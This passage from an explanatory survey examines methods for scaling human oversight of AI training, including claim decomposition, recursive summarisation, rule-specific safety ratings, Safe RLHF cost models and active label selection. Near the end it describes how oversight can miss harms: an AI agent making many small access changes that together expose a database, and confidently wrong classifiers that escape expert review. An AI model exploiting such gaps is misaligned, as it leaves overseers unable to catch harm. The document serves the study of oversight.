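Judgements took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. Shi and colleagues leave practitioners to decide whether the extra time is worthwhile, and they give the average times only in a chart. The information formula allows a rough calculation, which is not theirs. An ordinary label, at 61.6% accuracy, carries 0.039 bits, and a DxHF label, at 66.3%, carries 0.078 bits, almost exactly twice as much. DxHF therefore yields more information per second if an ordinary comparison takes more than about 18 seconds. If it takes less, the rater could make two ordinary judgements in the time one takes with DxHF.

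Most comparisons of this kind probably take longer than that. At the reading speeds de Langis and colleagues measured, 272 words take about a minute and a half, although the blurred text slowed people down. If an ordinary comparison takes 60 seconds and one with DxHF takes 78, the rater provides about 53% more information per minute. An extra 18 seconds would be trivial for seven-minute comparisons like those CH-Wang and colleagues timed, but longer answers contain more claims, so the delay would presumably grow.

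Like the earlier costing, the calculation assumes independent and evenly split errors, and it ignores the small cost of running the models. It also depends heavily on the 4.7-point gain. Going by the p-value, the true gain could plausibly be from about half a point to nine points. At nine points, the method is worthwhile if an ordinary comparison takes more than about eight seconds, but at half a point the comparison would have to take more than three minutes.

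### The labels behind the accuracy figures

The reference labels are themselves crowd judgements. Anthropic collected them for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) by having crowd workers chat with a model and pick the better of two replies. De Langis and colleagues point out that only one person rated each comparison. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers about 63% of the time. Anthropic didn't expect the workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with broken web links. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the dataset's labels are noisy.

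If 39% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect rater would match only 61% of them. The raters using DxHF matched 66.3%. So either the ten pairs in the study have more accurate labels than the rest of the dataset, or the study's raters tend to make the same mistakes as the original raters.

Random errors in the labels would hide some of the improvement. If a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, the raters' true accuracy would have risen from 73% to 83%, and the break-even time would hardly change, at 17 seconds. If the raters instead make the same mistakes as the crowd, part of the measured gain is just closer agreement with the crowd. Shi and colleagues report that DxHF brought people's answers closer to the consensus view. Closer agreement would be a problem for safety work whenever the crowd is wrong.

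The study also asked only about helpfulness. Shi and colleagues suggest that future versions could break answers down with honesty or harmlessness in mind, but they didn't test this. They also didn't measure cognitive load with NASA-TLX or any other workload scale. One worker said of highlighting important points with the ordinary interface, "I just did that manually in my head." Others found DxHF more confusing. These comments don't show whether the work became less tiring overall.

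### What splitting can lose

Shi and colleagues say that DxHF is a poor fit for judgements about tone, style or coherence, because these are qualities of the whole text. A reply to someone in distress might contain only sensible claims and still be cold. One worker warned that with DxHF "you do not read the text as a whole". The original text stays on the screen, but a rater who has just read two lists of claims may not want to read everything again.

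The model can also distort the text it splits. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes adds or changes words, but they don't think this affects the main comparison. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) tested four other claim-splitting methods on answers from Microsoft's Copilot and found that between 89% and 99% of the claims followed from the source text, depending on the method. If a pair of answers produces 20 claims and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one unfaithful claim is 18% for the best method and 90% for the worst.

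Faithful claims can still leave out information. The method with the fewest unfaithful claims omitted 44% of the checkable information. A claim can also lose the context that limited it. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles yields the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", though Smith might oppose regulation of everything else. In medical advice, the missing context could be the condition under which a dose is safe.

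DxHF's relevance shading poses another risk in safety work because it scores each claim by how well it fits the conversation. A dangerous aside could appear in pale grey while a harmless but relevant claim appears in black. It might be better to select passages by the standard the rater is applying.

*Evalet* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) breaks up long texts for people who check the verdicts of AI judges. It picks out the fragments that matter for a chosen criterion and labels what each one does. For example, when judging whether an explanation of immune cells is age-appropriate for a young child, it might label cells firing "microscopic guns" as war imagery. This captures some of the tone that a list of factual claims would miss. Using it, ten practitioners found 48% more cases where the AI's verdicts were inconsistent or didn't match their own judgement than they did using whole-text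 scores and explanations. But the fragments also gave them many more small verdicts to disagree with, so they may not have caught more of the serious mistakes.

Raters can also judge the parts of an answer without anyone splitting it first. CH-Wang and colleagues asked raters to mark passages they liked or disliked in the full text, give reasons, and then choose the better answer. This took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than choosing alone, presumably because most of the work is careful reading, which both tasks require. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each before-and-after pair became a training example.

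In blind comparisons of final quality, human judges preferred the model trained on these rewrites to one trained on ordinary choices, with a rating gap equivalent to winning about 73% of direct comparisons. The questions were everyday ones about reviews, news and articles, and the model was small, with 8 billion parameters. The raters hardly ever marked exactly the same passages, which CH-Wang and colleagues attribute to each person mentioning only some of the faults they would recognise. A partial list of faults is still useful for improving an answer, but for a safety check, several raters might have to mark the same answer before a developer could assume that an unmarked passage was harmless.

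## Dividing a large judgement into smaller ones

A rater using DxHF can still read both answers in full, but that isn't practical with a novel. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books using feedback from raters who had not read them. They split the summarising itself into small steps, and each rater judged one step.

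### Summaries of summaries

Software first cuts a book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). A language model from the GPT-3 family summarises each passage. The software then joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries, the model summarises the combined text, and the process repeats until a single summary covers the book. A typical book needs four levels of summaries. At each level the model also receives earlier summaries as context.

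Human raters, paid by the hour, wrote example summaries and said which of the model's summaries they preferred. They judged ordinary quality, such as accuracy and coverage, rather than safety. At every level, they judged a summary only against the text the model had just summarised, so a rater comparing two summaries of an entire novel had read only a few pages of other summaries.

Raters took more than 12 hours on average to read a full book and over an hour more to write a summary, which together is more than 50 times as long as one small task. Wu and colleagues estimate that in the time needed for 100,000 small tasks, raters could have read and summarized at most 2,000 books.

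The 50-fold saving applies when a rater gives only one label per book. A rater who has finished a novel can compare many summaries of it. If each comparison took five minutes, 50 comparisons would average about 19 minutes each, including the reading. That is close to the 10 to 15 minutes that raters often spent on a small task. But all 50 would concern the same book, so they would probably teach the model less than 50 spread over many books.

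Decomposition also wouldn't save time if someone had to check every step behind a single summary. At the lowest level, raters needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. Doing this for 200 passages takes more than 13 hours, which is longer than reading the book. Decomposition saves time when people judge a small sample of steps and rely on the model to generalise. The model generalised well here, since training on only the opening section of each book's tree worked about as well for whole books as training on the full tree. An auditor who has to vouch for one document can't rely on sampling in the same way, though a team could share the work.

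### How errors build up

For the final evaluation, raters did read whole books. Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent to be in the model's training data. Two raters read each book, wrote a summary and scored the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, scores that human-written summaries also sometimes received. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. Many read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

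Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual steps, because errors from every level end up in the final text. Suppose each step handles a given plot point correctly 95% of the time, and errors are independent. After three levels, the plot point is still correct with probability

0.95³ = 0.86

If each step keeps a given plot point 95% of the time, that point has an 81% chance of surviving four levels. If a summary contains 20 plot points, the chance that all of them survive three levels is about 5%. For a single plot point to survive three levels 95% of the time, each step would have to keep it 98.3% of the time.

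Errors probably aren't independent, because a garbled summary makes the next judgement harder. Wu and colleagues found that raters agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. A rater can also approve a mistake because the evidence against it lies outside the passage. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. The rater at the next level would see only the reported proposal, and might mark down a summary that correctly mentioned a dance.

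### One safety rule at a time

Developers can divide a safety rating by splitting the question instead of the text. DeepMind did this for Sparrow, a chatbot it described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). It wrote 23 rules, including ones against making threats, using stereotypes and pretending to be human. Raters in the United Kingdom saw one rule at a time, tried to make Sparrow break it, and judged whether it had.

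DeepMind compared this with asking raters about harm in general. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for general harm. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, but it works with any number of raters. Neither figure is high, but a rater looking only for medical advice has less to interpret than one deciding what counts as harmful.

The narrower ratings also produced better classifiers, which are models that predict whether a dialogue breaks a rule. Classifiers trained on ratings of specific rules scored 0.85, compared with 0.77 for those trained on ratings of general harm. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen acceptable dialogue, so guessing would score 0.5. After training, Sparrow broke the rules in 8% of the dialogues in which people tried to make it do so, and it resisted these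 attempts better than the baseline models. This is weaker evidence for splitting the question than the classifier result, because Sparrow's training also included other changes, such as showing raters evidence for its factual claims.

However, splitting a judgement can increase the total amount of reading. DeepMind gave each rater at most five rules. At that limit, checking one dialogue against all 23 rules takes at least five raters, each of whom has to read it. The method is cheaper when raters check only the rules that a dialogue is likely to break, but then someone or something has to choose those rules correctly.

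### Judging helpfulness and harm separately

When a rater has to pick the better of two answers, one may be more helpful and the other safer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is thorough and well organised, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. If raters can only make a single choice, each has to decide privately how to weigh helpfulness against harm.

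Dai and colleagues had raters follow a two-stage procedure from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgements. The rater first checks a question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm, and may label the exchange "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. The rater then ranks answers to the same question by helpfulness, meaning clarity, relevance and quality, and then separately by harmlessness. In the serial-killer example, the thorough answer should rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

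Dai and colleagues selected 70 raters from about 200 candidates, using a test that required them to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers. The raters earned between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour, roughly twice the local average or a little more. In early consultations, the researchers learned that raters could find it hard to keep the two dimensions apart, so they wrote two guides with explanations and examples. Separate questions spare raters a trade-off, but they don't automatically reduce cognitive load, because raters have to learn an unfamiliar distinction and answer more questions about each pair.

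The agreement figures are mixed. The table includes a rough conversion to kappa, which assumes that raters choose each side of a comparison equally often, except for the safe/unsafe label, where it uses the dataset's actual split of 45% safe and 55% unsafe.

| Judgement | Source | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall preference | Dai and colleagues | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| Helpfulness | Dai and colleagues | 69.00% | 0.38 |
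| Harmlessness | Dai and colleagues | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| Helpfulness | *BeaverTails* | 62.39% | 0.25 |
| Harmlessness | *BeaverTails* | 60.91% | 0.22 |
| Safe or unsafe | *BeaverTails* | 81.68% | 0.63 |

In the Safe RLHF study, raters agreed more on the separate rankings than on the overall preference. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall ones. In the larger BeaverTails dataset, however, agreement on the separate rankings was about as low as agreement on the overall preference in Safe RLHF. The two datasets contain different answers, so this isn't a direct test, but it suggests that the benefit of separate rankings may not be reliable. Raters agreed much more on the safe/unsafe label than on any ranking. This may be partly because many answers are obviously safe or unsafe, whereas a ranking can force a choice between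 two similar answers.

### A reward model and a cost model

Dai and colleagues used the helpfulness rankings to train an ordinary reward model. They used the harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe labels to train a cost model, which gives an answer a higher score C the more harmful it is. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(C(worse) − C(milder)) − log σ(s₁ × C(worse)) − log σ(s₂ × C(milder))

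Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), "worse" is the answer the rater ranked as more harmful, and s₁ and s₂ are +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for a harmless one. The term with the difference between the two costs is the Bradley–Terry model again. The other two terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

The labels determine where zero falls on the cost scale. Suppose both answers are harmful and the model gives them costs of 2 and 1. Lowering both costs by 3, to −1 and −2, would leave the Bradley–Terry part unchanged, but the model would then treat both answers as harmless. The label parts would rise from 0.44 to 3.44, so training pushes the costs back up.

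*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the ranking part still makes the cost model assign a higher cost to one of two harmless answers. It also reports that the cost model heavily penalises alarming words regardless of context, and proposes replacing it with a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. But rankings do seem to be useful, because training reduced harm much less when Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with a plain safety classifier.

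The two models come together in the last step of training, which maximises

average reward − λ × average cost

The algorithm raises the weight λ when the average harm score exceeds a set limit and lowers it when the score is below the limit. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjusted weight did.

Raters judged 53.08% of answers to a set of test questions harmful when they came from Alpaca-7B, a small model with little safety training. After three rounds of rating and training, that share fell to 2.45%. Raters also preferred the final model for helpfulness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original.

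Much of that improvement could have come from collecting more data, including new questions that researchers wrote to provoke harmful answers. For a fairer comparison, Dai and colleagues used only the first-round answers, had raters give one overall preference for each pair, and trained a model on those preferences with ordinary RLHF. As judged by GPT-4, this model became notably more helpful but improved much less on harmlessness than the Safe RLHF model. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) collected both overall and separate judgements on the same questions and answers, and the separate judgements again produced the better model. Both comparisons changed the training algorithm as well as the raters' questions, so they support the combination but can't show how much of the benefit came from asking separately.

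### Testing the result before release

Safe RLHF tries to keep the average cost below a limit but gives no guarantee that it will succeed. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test. Their method sets aside some of the questions and trains a candidate model on the rest, with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost. The candidate then answers the reserved questions, and the cost model scores the answers. From m answers, the method calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

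upper bound = average + t × standard deviation / √m

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on how much risk of a wrong approval the developer accepts. If the bound is at or below the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on an earlier model.

For example, suppose the candidate's answers have an average cost 0.2 below the limit, with a standard deviation of 2, and the developer accepts a 5% risk. With 100 answers, the upper bound on the average cost is 0.13 above the limit, and the model fails. With 400 answers and the same average, the bound is 0.04 below the limit, and the model passes. The cost model scores the extra 300 answers, so they need no human judgements.

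But the guarantee covers only the average cost as scored by the cost model, which can be wrong. Dai and colleagues' general-purpose cost model, which is not the one used in this method, misjudged whether an answer was safe about one time in seven. An average can also hide rare, disastrous answers. If 97 answers have a cost of −1 and three have a cost of 10, the average is −0.67, well below zero. And if one answer in 1,000 is catastrophic, a test of 400 answers has a two-thirds chance of containing none.

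Chittepu and colleagues also trained the cost model only on rankings, without safe/unsafe labels, so a limit of zero no longer marks the boundary between harmful and harmless. Developers would have to establish that boundary another way before they could infer much about actual harm from the guarantee. In experiments on three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced models that met the limit with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods.

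### Turning a request into small decisions

These raters all judge something a model has already written, but people can also make the small judgements beforehand. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) designed a system that asks non-experts what they want before a model builds it. They tested it on planning a website, so the test concerned helpfulness.

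A user starts with a short request, such as to build a recipe-sharing platform. The system turns it into a tree with five main branches: product overview, core functions, technical requirements such as speed, business rules, and design. It then works through the smallest branches one at a time, asking closed questions in which the user picks or ranks options. The user can also answer "DontCare" or "DontKnow". After each branch, the system summarises the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit them. Once it has covered every branch, a model writes a full requirements document.

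Zhou and colleagues report a 54% improvement in "alignment", meaning the share of a hidden checklist that the document satisfies. They had language models write a requirements document for each of 37 real websites, then broke each requirements document down into a checklist. Another language model simulated the users, playing a non-expert although it knew the hidden document. A further model judged the results.

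| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The 54% figure is the relative gain from 0.359 to 0.554, the largest in the table. *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, the version published at the ICML conference, repeats the figure in its abstract. For Gemini, free conversation did worse than asking no questions. Compared with the coding tool, the gain was 19%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tree improved on free conversation by 9% and on the coding tool by less than 4%.

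Only one real user tested the system, working through ten cases with GPT-5. The documents matched the hidden requirements better as the user answered more questions, and the user said the system gave detailed control. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that real people do better with the tree than with an ordinary conversation. Zhou and colleagues also found that the simulated user's answers matched those of real people about 68% of the time, while two people matched each other about 72% of the time. None of these figures measures how much time or effort the tree saves.

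*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a programming tool that asks programmers about design decisions and keeps their answers in a visible list. Five of the programmers who tried it said the questions made them think more deeply about decisions they were already considering. Others answered without much thought, so breaking a request into questions doesn't guarantee a considered answer to each one.

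Zhou and colleagues then trained the questioning model with a penalty for every "DontCare" answer. This slightly improved the documents, but it could be harmful in safety work. A user may not care about access controls because they have never seen a break-in, and a system that learns to avoid such questions would leave access controls unaddressed. Zhou and colleagues warn that an early misunderstanding can spread through later decisions, and say the system is not intended for safety-critical uses.

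### Harms that no single part contains

The main objection to dividing judgements is that some harms appear only in the whole. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel with many small signs of growing resentment, each too minor for a chapter summary, that together form a major theme. In safety work, an AI agent might make 50 small changes to a company's access settings, and a rater could reasonably approve each one without noticing that together they leave a customer database open to the public.

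One response is to show raters more of the original text. Wu and colleagues wanted raters to treat the lower-level summaries as an aid and consult the book when something seemed wrong. They didn't do this, partly because their model could process only 2,048 tokens at a time and partly because it would have made the raters' task harder. Newer models can process a whole book at once, which removes the first obstacle but not the second. Raters would also check the book only if something in the summary seemed wrong, and the signs of resentment would already be missing from the summary.

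A list of all the parts is easier to consult than the full original. One programmer using Aporia reread the list to check that their decisions didn't conflict. A rater could check the 50 access changes in the same way, if the list includes what each change allows and the rater knows which combinations are dangerous.

Another response is to add a general question to the specific ones. When DeepMind asked about general harm, raters found harms that its specific rules had missed in 19 of 566 dialogues, or about 3%. So the specific rules covered most of what people noticed, and a general question is useful for finding missing rules. But raters agree less about general harm than about specific rules, and they can only identify harms visible within one dialogue.

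Some harms are visible only across thousands of dialogues. A chatbot might suggest nursing to women and engineering to men slightly more often than the reverse, while every answer remains polite and sensible. DeepMind calls these distributional harms, and it found that Sparrow could show such biases even though it had learned to follow the rules. Raters wouldn't find them by reading each dialogue more carefully, because the bias appears only when answers are compared. Developers can instead ask the model large sets of matched questions and compare the answers statistically, which takes little rater time. They have to decide in advance which groups to compare, so a test that swaps men's and women's names won't reveal a bias against people who write in dialect.

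## Choosing which items people label

Dividing a judgement makes each part easier, but it can increase the total work. Active selection is meant to reduce the number of judgements instead. An algorithm searches unlabelled material for the items whose labels are likely to improve the model most, and people label only those.

A label that the model could already predict adds little information, so the algorithm picks items the model is unsure about. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) credits the basic method, uncertainty sampling, to a 1994 paper by Lewis and Gale. *Rule Writing or Annotation* explains that when there were two possible labels, Lewis and Gale picked the items whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5. Another method trains several models, called a committee, and picks the items on which they disagree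 most.

Some systems also use low confidence to decide whether a person or a model gives the final verdict on an item. In active selection, low confidence only determines which labels developers collect for training.

### Questions that nobody can answer

A model can be uncertain because it hasn't learned the answer, or because people can't answer the question reliably. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a robot that needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. A correct answer to a comparison of 4.9 with 5.1 would rule out half the possibilities, which is as useful as any answer could be, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds.

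Bıyık and colleagues therefore choose questions by information gain:

gain = uncertainty about the person's answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew the person's preferences

For 4.9 against 5.1, both terms are about one bit, so the gain is close to zero. For 2 against 8, the robot's uncertainty about the answer is just as high, but most people can answer easily, so the second term is small and the gain is much larger.

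A popular earlier method lacked the second term, and Bıyık and colleagues proved that its ideal question would show the person two identical movements. They also subtract a penalty for each question, such as the time it takes to answer, and stop asking when the penalty exceeds the value of even the best question. In user tests, people found their questions easier than those from the earlier method.

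### Google's unsafe advertisements

According to Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*, the company blocked or removed 8.3 billion adverts that year, far more than people could review one by one. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google trains models for this work with labels from a small number of human experts. This is a safety task, though their example of unsafe content is fairly mild: clickbait. The process is a loop:

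1. A language model receives a description of the unwanted content and labels a large pool of adverts. Less than 1% of real adverts are clickbait, and the model misses many of those because it has had no training on the task yet.
2. Software sorts the adverts labelled "clickbait" into clusters of similar ones, and does the same for those labelled "benign". Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model may be confusing the two.
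3. In each overlap, the software finds the adverts that are closest to each other but have opposite labels. It might pair "The stretch doctors don't want you to know" with "The stretch doctors recommend". Experts label both. If there are too many pairs for the budget, those covering more of the pool take priority.
4. The software randomly divides the experts' labels into a training set and a test set, and retrains the model. The loop then repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

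Krause and Chang tested the process on an easier task and a harder one, using two small Gemini models with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 labels per task from crowd workers. The expert-labelled training sets contained about 450 adverts for the easier task and 250 for the harder one. The table shows agreement with experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

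| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, selected expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Smaller model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, selected expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model's agreement with experts rose by 55–65%. The smaller model's agreement hardly changed, though it did as well with a few hundred labels as with 100,000. Every model stopped improving well before it reached the experts' level.

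The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, which Krause and Chang say have used up to 10,000 times less data with the same or better quality. They publish no test scores for those systems. In these experiments, the reduction was between 220-fold and 400-fold, which they round up to three orders of magnitude.

### How much of the gain came from selection

The comparison changed three things at once. Experts replaced crowd workers, borderline cases replaced ordinary adverts, and the share of harmful adverts rose from about 5% to about 40%. The crowd data contained roughly 5,000 harmful examples, 28 to 50 times as many as the 100 to 180 in the expert training sets. To isolate the effect of selection, Google could have had experts label a random sample of adverts, or crowd workers label the selected ones.

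Krause and Chang themselves put much weight on label quality. In their experience, experts need to agree with each other at a kappa above 0.8 before their labels reliably beat crowd labels. (On the harder task, 0.78 was enough.)

The test may also have favoured the new method, because the test adverts came from the same selected borderline cases as the expert training data, while the crowd-trained models had learned from ordinary adverts. A kappa of 0.56 on borderline cases is weak evidence of how well the model handles typical ones.

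Pay doesn't fall in proportion to the number of labels, either. Two experts rated each advert, and the test set needed labels too. For the easier task, that makes about 700 adverts and 1,400 judgements, so the number of human judgements fell about 70-fold. If a crowd label costs $0.75, as in the costing at the start, and an expert earns $100 an hour and takes five minutes per judgement, the 100,000 crowd labels cost $75,000 and the expert labels about $11,700. That is about a sixfold saving, before the cost of training experts until they agree. The saving is still substantial, and Google may make it repeatedly, because a change in policy can require an entirely new dataset.

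### An ensemble that measures uncertainty

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) applied active selection to preference comparisons between chatbot answers. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, supplied all the preferences in place of human raters. The prompts covered general tasks such as writing, coding and maths, rather than safety.

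In the standard "offline" method, raters compare answers from the original model, and training begins after they have made all their choices. As the language model improves, it starts to write different kinds of answers from the ones the raters compared. Asghari and colleagues instead update the reward model and then the language model after every 64 choices, so raters compare the current model's answers in each new batch.

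Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then get much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with what they call an affirmative nudge, a small positive number ε in the training signal for each answer:

signal = P(this answer beats the other) − ½ + ε

A positive signal makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of winning, the signals without the nudge are +0.20 for that answer and −0.20 for the other. With an ε of 0.01, they become +0.21 and −0.19. Making a bad answer less likely doesn't determine what the model writes instead, so the nudge may help by slightly favouring the model's own answers overall, which keeps it near text it already writes.

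To measure uncertainty, Asghari and colleagues add 100 small networks to the reward model, which increases its size by less than 5%. Each network combines a fixed random part with a part that learns, so the networks give different scores at first. They all train on the same choices, and their scores should converge where those choices are informative and stay different elsewhere.

For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, which can form 120 pairs. Each of the 100 networks predicts the probability that the first answer in a pair would win, and the algorithm shows the rater the pair on which these predictions vary most. If half the networks give the first answer a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16. If they all give it 50%, the variance is zero. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so uncertainty sampling based on that average would rank the two pairs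 equally. But the rater's choice would give the reward model a lot of information in the first case, while the second resembles the comparison of 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

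### From 20,000 choices to a projected billion

This algorithm performed as well with fewer than 20,000 choices as the offline method did with 200,000. Performance here means how often the simulated rater preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. If human comparisons cost $1 each, the low end of Lambert's estimate, collecting 180,000 fewer would save $180,000. Extra computing would use up some of that saving, since the model writes 16 answers per prompt instead of two.

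Selection accounts for only part of the tenfold gain, since a version that updated online but chose pairs at random also did much better than the offline method.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, with one million choices matching a billion offline. This is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve of the same form to each method's results:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^−b

Here n is the number of choices, and a and b are fitted separately for each method. The offline experiment ended at 200,000 choices, so a billion is 5,000 times the largest number tested. Projections this far beyond the data are very sensitive to b. If the offline method's true b were 10% higher and its curve still passed through the same point at 200,000, the method would need about 460 million choices rather than a billion.

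The tenfold gain was measured with a simulated rater, and real raters might not reproduce it. The simulated rater turns scores into choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which the reward model also uses to learn from those choices. Real raters get tired, and they make mistakes even when one option is clearly better.

### When random selection does as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from active selection, including on Anthropic's harmlessness data. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. AI judges served as raters. Their selection rule chose prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then pairs with the largest estimated difference in quality. Models trained this way did not consistently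 win more comparisons than models trained on randomly picked pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long.

Active selection helped when training was unstable. With one small model, Gemma-2B, some of the harmlessness runs that used random selection collapsed. Average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points with random selection under two of the judges, but hardly changed with active selection. The differences were far smaller with two newer models.

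*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also used an AI judge and general prompts, but compared many selection rules. The researchers collected answers from 30 language models, then used the pairs each rule selected to train a language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the average improvement on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

| Pairs selected | Language model | Reward model |
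|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Training on the most uncertain pairs produced a worse language model than training on random pairs. It produced a slightly better reward model, but the improvement was smaller than the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Pairs with a large expected gap worked best for both models. Two rules that select such pairs produced better language models from 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did from 60,000. The reduction in pairs was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match training on a full dataset collected without active selection.

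A predictable label can still be useful in DPO, which trains the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. Two strong answers make a poor training pair, even if nobody could have predicted which would win. Raters can probably also judge a pair with a large gap in quality more quickly and reliably, although this was not tested with people.

Oh and colleagues also favoured large gaps, but without success, possibly because all their answers came from the model being trained. Even the most different of those answers may have been fairly similar, whereas 30 models of varying ability produce many clearly better and worse answers.

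### Harder questions for the rater

Most of these studies measure cost by counting labels, which assumes that every label costs the same. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) warns that active selection tends to pick difficult and ambiguous items, and suggests that actual labelling time is probably the best measure of cost.

*dopanim* (2024), a dataset of photographs of animals that look alike, includes the time people took to identify each one. When its creators simulated uncertainty sampling on the photographs, the selected ones had taken people almost a second longer on average, but the model still learned more from the same number of labels. Identifying animals is not a safety task, though, and a borderline case of harassment could plausibly take much longer to label than an easy one.

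*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language technology. Those who had used active selection named hard cases as the biggest obstacle but were generally satisfied. Of the 33 who had recently run such a project with human raters, 28 would do so again.

People also make more mistakes on hard items, and the information formula can be used to calculate when this cancels the benefit of choosing them. Suppose a model gives an easy item a 95% chance of being harmless, and a rater judges such items correctly 90% of the time. The label carries about 0.12 bits. If the model gives a hard item a 50% chance of being harmless and the rater is right 75% of the time, the label carries 0.19 bits. The hard item then yields more information per minute of rating time unless it takes over about 60% longer to label.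 If the rater is right only 70% of the time on hard items, the two labels are almost equally informative, and below that the easy item is more informative. So it makes sense that Google paired active selection with experts.

A developer without experts can try to learn which raters to trust. Erskine and colleagues simulated groups of raters of varying reliability, some deliberately misleading. Their system asked for feedback on the actions it was most uncertain about and gave more weight to raters it estimated to be reliable. It learned faster than the comparison methods in most of the tests and outperformed them at controlling blood sugar in simulated patients with diabetes.

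Another option is to tell the rater what to look at. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. From the demonstrations, the robot's software estimates which features of the task the person taught well, which they neglected and which are irrelevant. The person then compares movements that differ in the neglected feature, along with an explanation that this feature is the source of the software's uncertainty. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and the two worked best together. The robot's distance from people affects their safety, but the comparisons themselves put nobody at risk.

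The explanation also limits what the robot can learn. Its software assumes that the person ignores every other feature, so the answer can't correct mistakes about those features. If the software wrongly infers that the person has already taught it to keep the mug upright, its later questions won't reveal the mistake.

### Errors that selection hides

A similar problem affects any method that selects items by uncertainty, because a model can be confident and wrong. For example, Google's model might label a new type of investment scam benign every time. If the scam adverts formed their own cluster, with no adverts labelled harmful nearby, there would be no overlap and the software wouldn't send any of them to the experts. The model's test score wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the test set comes from the same overlaps.

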